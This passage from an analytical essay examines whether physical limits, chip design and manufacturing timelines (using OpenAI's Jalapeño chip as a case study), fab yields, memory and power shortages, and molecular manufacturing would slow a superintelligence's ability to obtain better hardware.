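Quantum computers also use reversible operations, and some experimental ones switch single bits as fast as the Margolus–Levitin theorem allows. They are far better than ordinary computers at certain problems, such as factoring and simulating molecules. When a problem can only be solved by trying possible answers, they can at best reduce the number of trials to about its square root. Markov argues that Amdahl's law limits their benefit for software with many different steps. They also have to spend most of their operations correcting errors. No known quantum method would make training or running today's AI models much cheaper in practice. A superintelligence might find one, or use quantum computers to simulate new materials for ordinary chips.

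### How much physics settles

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that physical limits on computation "will not be overcome by any future hardware paradigm". He is almost certainly right, which would mean that computing power can't grow without end. That would rule out infinite intelligence, but few forecasters expect it.

The LessWrong post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that Landauer's limit would make further gains in intelligence too expensive before any singularity arrived. It assumes that reversible computing will stay impractical and that each gain will need much more computation than the last. The post estimates that energy near the limit would cost about one euro per 10^22 FLOP. At that price, the electricity for a training run as large as Grok 4's would cost €50,000, whereas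 Epoch AI's estimate for the whole run was $490 million. A developer could use thousands of times as much computation before electricity alone cost as much as Grok 4's training run did.

In reply to the post, Steven Byrnes wrote that a computer with the abilities of a brain could use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity would cost $20 an hour, so his multiple is a little too high. At 1,000 times the brain's energy, the electricity would cost $2 an hour.

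Engineers run into practical limits long before the fundamental physical ones. These practical limits matter more for forecasts, but they are also less certain. Optical theory seemed to show that the 193-nanometre lasers used in chip factories couldn't make features much smaller than about 70 nanometres. Engineers still used them to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation, by distorting the patterns in advance to allow for the blur and exposing each layer several times. Other forecasts have been too optimistic. An industry roadmap predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

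The transistors in Ho and colleagues' most favourable case are 2.5 nanometres wide, but the industry's 2022 roadmap expected the spacing of transistors to shrink only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. It also expected the voltage to fall to about 0.6 volts. By the formula for charging wires, those two changes together would cut energy use by a factor of about 1.7. If energy efficiency instead kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it had for graphics chips over the previous 15 years, chips would still take about 21 years to achieve the 207-fold improvement in Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

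## Designing and building better hardware

A superintelligence that had run out of software improvements could design a chip closer to the physical limits, but a factory would still have to make it. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent and unusually well-documented example of how long that takes. OpenAI designed it with the American chip company Broadcom to run language models rather than train them.

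### From a design to a working data centre

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides designing and building a chip into thirteen stages. The early stages happen almost entirely on computers. Engineers decide what the chip must do, divide it into blocks and write code that describes how data moves through its circuits. They then test the code, because errors are much cheaper to fix there than in a manufactured chip. This testing can take up to 70% of the project's effort. Software then translates the code into logic gates, arranges the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step they call tape-out.

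The manufacturer turns the layout into a set of masks, the stencils used to project each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer. A set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. The wafers then go through thousands of steps over three to four months. Engineers test the first chips, and if they find a serious fault, they have to order new masks and wait again. *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025), a brochure from Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reports that at least 58% of custom chips needed new masks in 2024.

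Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give dates for OpenAI's chip:

| Stage | Dates | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, design and verification | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | Mostly thought |
| Making the first samples | November 2025 to about May 2026 | Physical |
| Testing, software and a corrected version | From about May 2026 | Both |
| Volume production and installation | During 2027, mostly at the end | Mostly physical |

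Estimates of chip design costs vary widely. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, which announces an investment in a chip-design start-up, puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, of which 50–70% is labour. It gives $200–250 million for the older 7-nanometre generation, but SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that several start-ups produced such chips for $50–75 million. Even $650 million is less than 2% of the cost of the New Carlisle data centre. An AI that designed chips for free would make specialised chips affordable for many more companies, but it would barely reduce the cost of a large data centre.

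### How much time faster design would save

Amdahl's law applies to this timetable as it does to a program. From July 2024 to tape-out in November 2025 is 16 months, and from there to the end of 2027, when most of the chips should arrive, is another 25. If design had taken no time at all, the whole cycle would have been

(16 + 25) ÷ 25 ≈ 1.6

times as fast. If AI had made design ten times as fast, the gain would have been 1.5-fold, so most of the benefit comes well before design becomes instant.

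The result doesn't depend much on whose dates we use. In its announcement of the chip, OpenAI (2026) reports only nine months from initial design to tape-out and plans the first installations for the end of 2026, 13 months after tape-out. Using those dates, instant design would make the cycle 1.7 times as fast.

Some of the time after tape-out also goes to thinking. The first version of Jalapeño worked, but by August 2026 OpenAI had a second version in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt. A perfect designer would have got everything right the first time. If that saved six months, the remaining work would take 19 months and the cycle would be about 2.2 times as fast as the real one.

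A company can start designing one chip before it finishes the last. Synopsys says that makers of AI chips have gone from a new release every 18 to 24 months to one every 12. A superintelligence could send a new design to the factory every week if it could pay for the masks. But each design could use only the test results already available, so the designs sent in the first few months would all rest on the same evidence.

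### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known AI system in this field is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. Blocks that exchange a lot of data should sit close together, but the wires between them need room. AlphaChip places one block at a time and improves through reinforcement learning, with a score based on wire length, congestion and layout density. In 2021, its creators reported in *Nature* that it could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than human ones.

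Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised. In their original tests, human experts and simulated annealing both did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it accepts.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that these tests had crippled the system. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip, and Dean is Google's chief scientist. They objected that the critics had not let AlphaChip practise on other chips first, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. They also objected that the critics had run 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and used designs for outdated factories. *Nature*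 had investigated the original paper and let it stand with an addendum. Google had used 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, 256 programs to collect experience, twice the recommended amount of training and designs for a 7-nanometre process. Annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, although AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. On one design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial program fewer than three. The score that AlphaChip is trained to improve was also a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout.

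The critics have the stronger argument on public test cases. Google's engineers presumably wouldn't keep using AlphaChip on expensive products if it made them worse, but outsiders can't check how it compares with the alternatives on those products. Whoever is right, even instant placement would hardly shorten a 16-month chip project, because the human experts in these tests took under 12 hours per layout. AlphaEvolve made a similarly local improvement when it removed unnecessary bits from a Google circuit.

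AI agents have since begun to design small chips from start to finish. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, describe an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours without human help. They estimate that the processor would perform about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. According to the reference list of *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware research, the same team reported two months later that a new version of the agent had built an AI inference accelerator in 80 hours.

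The processor's design was ready to send to a factory, but that does not guarantee a working chip. It is also only about 70 micrometres across, roughly the width of a hair. Jalapeño's main piece of silicon has more than 100,000 times the area. Large chips are harder to design mainly because their parts can interact in so many ways. Wong and colleagues say that engineers cover about 90% of their test cases quickly but may need weeks of specialised work for the rest.

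Jalapeño is an example of a leading chip designed with help from AI. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had reduced the area of two types of arithmetic block by 8% and 10%. OpenAI also credits its models with speeding up parts of the design, but Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that Broadcom saves time by reusing circuits from earlier customers' chips. A custom chip normally takes 18 to 24 months to design, so Jalapeño's 16 months is fast but not unprecedented, and nobody knows how much of the difference came from AI.

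AI probably helped more with the software. Engineers guided the early work on kernels for the new chip, but OpenAI's coding model later wrote kernels for a DeepSeek model without help from the company's kernel team. Throughput in some tests more than doubled in under two weeks. In OpenAI's tests, some of which Shan and colleagues watched in the laboratory, Jalapeño produced more tokens per unit of power than any Nvidia chip they had been able to test. Its peak arithmetic efficiency is less remarkable, at about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule compared with 15 to 19 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin, which is made with the same manufacturing process. A new design can reduce the waste in how a chip uses its transistors, but making the transistors themselves more efficient requires better manufacturing.

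Investors expect AI to do much more. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reports that the company Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after leaving Google was worth $4 billion within two months of its launch.

### Why factories learn slowly

Chip designers use a factory's process design kit, a set of files that describe how its transistors and wires behave, to learn what the factory can make. Wong and colleagues explain that the earliest versions come entirely from computer simulation. The manufacturer then makes test wafers, measures them and corrects the files. Intel gave customers an early kit for its 18A process in September 2022 and the final one in July 2024, and launched the first processors made with 18A in January 2026.

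Intel took 40 months to get from an early kit to a product. Each complete run takes three to four months, so Intel had time for about 10 to 13 runs in sequence, although it could run many wafers in parallel and test some groups of steps separately. A superintelligence could learn more from each wafer and choose better experiments. It might also build much better simulations, but engineers need measurements to find out where a simulation is wrong, especially for a material or machine that nobody has used before.

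So many trials are necessary partly because small failure rates add up. If a wafer needs 1,000 steps and each one succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips survive them all. At 99.99%, 90% survive. Size matters too. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. For a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, 0.2 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 20%, and 0.1 gives 45%. Halving the defects therefore more than doubles the output of the same factory.

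Good design can make up for some of this. Jalapeño has spare cores and memory channels, so a chip with a few faulty ones can still be sold. A superintelligence could probably also find causes of defects that engineers have missed, if it could see the factory's records. Manufacturers guard these records so closely that even their largest customers never see the temperatures and chemicals in a recipe.

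Chipmaking machines are another obstacle. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Each has more than 100,000 parts, many from suppliers with no close substitute. A new factory also takes years to build and bring into production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, with a process it already used in Taiwan.

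### Shortages of memory and electricity

A chip is of little use without memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold everything it would make in 2026. In May 2026, Wong and colleagues wrote that chip designers increasingly had to tell suppliers early how many wafers and how much memory and packaging they would need, to secure capacity. A memory shortage could therefore delay the use of a better processor. A superintelligence might design a model that needs less memory, but more memory would have to come from factories that face the same delays as TSMC's.

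Shan and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI was short of power for its data centres, rather than money or floor space, and that Nvidia described the whole industry the same way. Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power, as xAI does with gas turbines at its Colossus 2 site.

A set of 128 Jalapeño chips, with the computers that control them, draws about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, the 100 megawatts that OpenAI is aiming for next would power about 80,000 chips, if none of it went to cooling. A superintelligence can't increase a site's power supply just by reasoning, but a better chip can do more work with the same power. By Nvidia's figures, its new Vera Rubin racks produce 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as the earlier GB200 racks. An owner who replaced GB200 racks with Vera Rubin racks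 could get several times as much work from a site with the same power supply, but would have to buy all the chips again.

### Building many more chips

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between improving chip technology, which makes each chip better, and expanding chip production, which makes more chips. AI could accelerate both. Better chips could lead to AI that is better at designing chips, and robots could build factories that make chips for more AI systems and more robots. If the growth comes from production, the world still depends on hardware and builds far more of it.

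In what they call a rough research note, they estimate how far production could grow before it ran out of energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and they suggest that this share could rise 100-fold. They also think that solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, that makes

100 × 3,000 = 300,000

or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add a further billionfold, or 9 orders.

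The figure for Earth is too generous. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the light couldn't supply this much even if they covered Earth's entire surface. Covering a tenth of the land would provide about 30 times present energy use, which reduces the total to roughly 3,000-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. AI's share of electricity has also risen since. If each of the world's 20 million AI chips draws about a kilowatt with its cooling, they already use around 0.6% of the world's electricity.

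Production would still have room to grow enormously, so its growth rate matters more than its eventual limit. The number of AI chips now doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 3,000-fold increase would take almost nine years. Chipmakers have kept up this pace partly by diverting factory capacity, memory and electricity from other uses, which they can't do indefinitely.

Forethought expects AI to speed up physical production in stages, in what it calls an industrial explosion. At first, AI systems would direct human workers. If that made workers twice as productive and organisations three times as effective, and if twice as many people did manual work, output would rise about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories.

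Forethought estimates how fast a robot economy could grow by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value. If they had used all of that added value to build more factories, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times as fast, so it expects the first doublings to take about a year or less. If costs then fell as they have across the economy, the doubling time would halve after every three doublings. Starting from a doubling time of one year, capital could double any number of times within six years, until it reached some physical limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which Forethought takes as evidence that complex machines might eventually do the same.

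This calculation is useful, but an average over all of manufacturing is a poor guide to its slowest parts. A robot economy that could double its steel output every year would still produce no more advanced chips if it couldn't make more lithography machines. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back the rest. More robots also wouldn't finish a given wafer much sooner, since many of the steps depend on how fast materials grow, heat up or react. They would allow more factories to run at once, which would increase the supply of chips but do little to shorten the delay between a new idea and its first test.

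### Building with single atoms

If a machine could assemble products atom by atom, a superintelligence might need neither chip factories nor their suppliers. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs for them in *Nanosystems* (1992). His evidence that they are possible comes largely from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins according to instructions in the cell's genes. Drexler's machines would instead work in a vacuum, with stiff arms that press reactive molecules onto exact spots on a growing object. He calculated that a desktop system could make about a kilogram of product an hour.

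Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that this was impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where a bond forms, and he said a machine would have no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He also expected the atoms to stick to the fingers that carried them, because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms.

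Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without them. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would use mechanical positioning to do what enzymes do, without water. Smalley's argument about fingers doesn't refute this, but Drexler had no working machine to prove his point. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such systems might become.

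Moving single atoms is possible. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms at a temperature close to absolute zero. Making material in bulk this way would take a vast number of machines. Smalley calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make some 30 grams of material. A billion billion such machines could do it in under a thousandth of a second. The proposal therefore depends on machines that can copy themselves, which nobody has built.

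A superintelligence might find a way to make molecular manufacturing work, and biology is a good reason not to dismiss the idea. But someone would have to build the first machine with existing tools, then find out by experiment which reactions work and how often they fail. Chip engineers need years for that kind of work even when they start from a working process. Molecular manufacturing might eventually remove most of the delays in making hardware, but there is little basis for forecasting that it would do so within months.

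### How long the wait would be

A superintelligence with a perfect design and a place in an existing factory would probably have large numbers of better chips in one and a half to two years, judging by Jalapeño's timetable. Spending more money could shorten this a little. Each set of masks costs $30 million, so for $300 million the superintelligence could test ten versions at once, instead of testing one and waiting to correct it. It could also outbid other customers for factory time and memory, but those customers would then get fewer chips.

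Larger improvements would take longer. A new manufacturing process took Intel more than three years after the first kits reached customers, and a new factory takes about as long to build. AI could shorten both, perhaps considerably, but no one has measured by how much. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a system that can wait several years and spend tens of billions of dollars. It is much weaker for a system that needs better hardware within a year, because even if the design took no time, the hardware would still be in the factory or waiting for memory and power.
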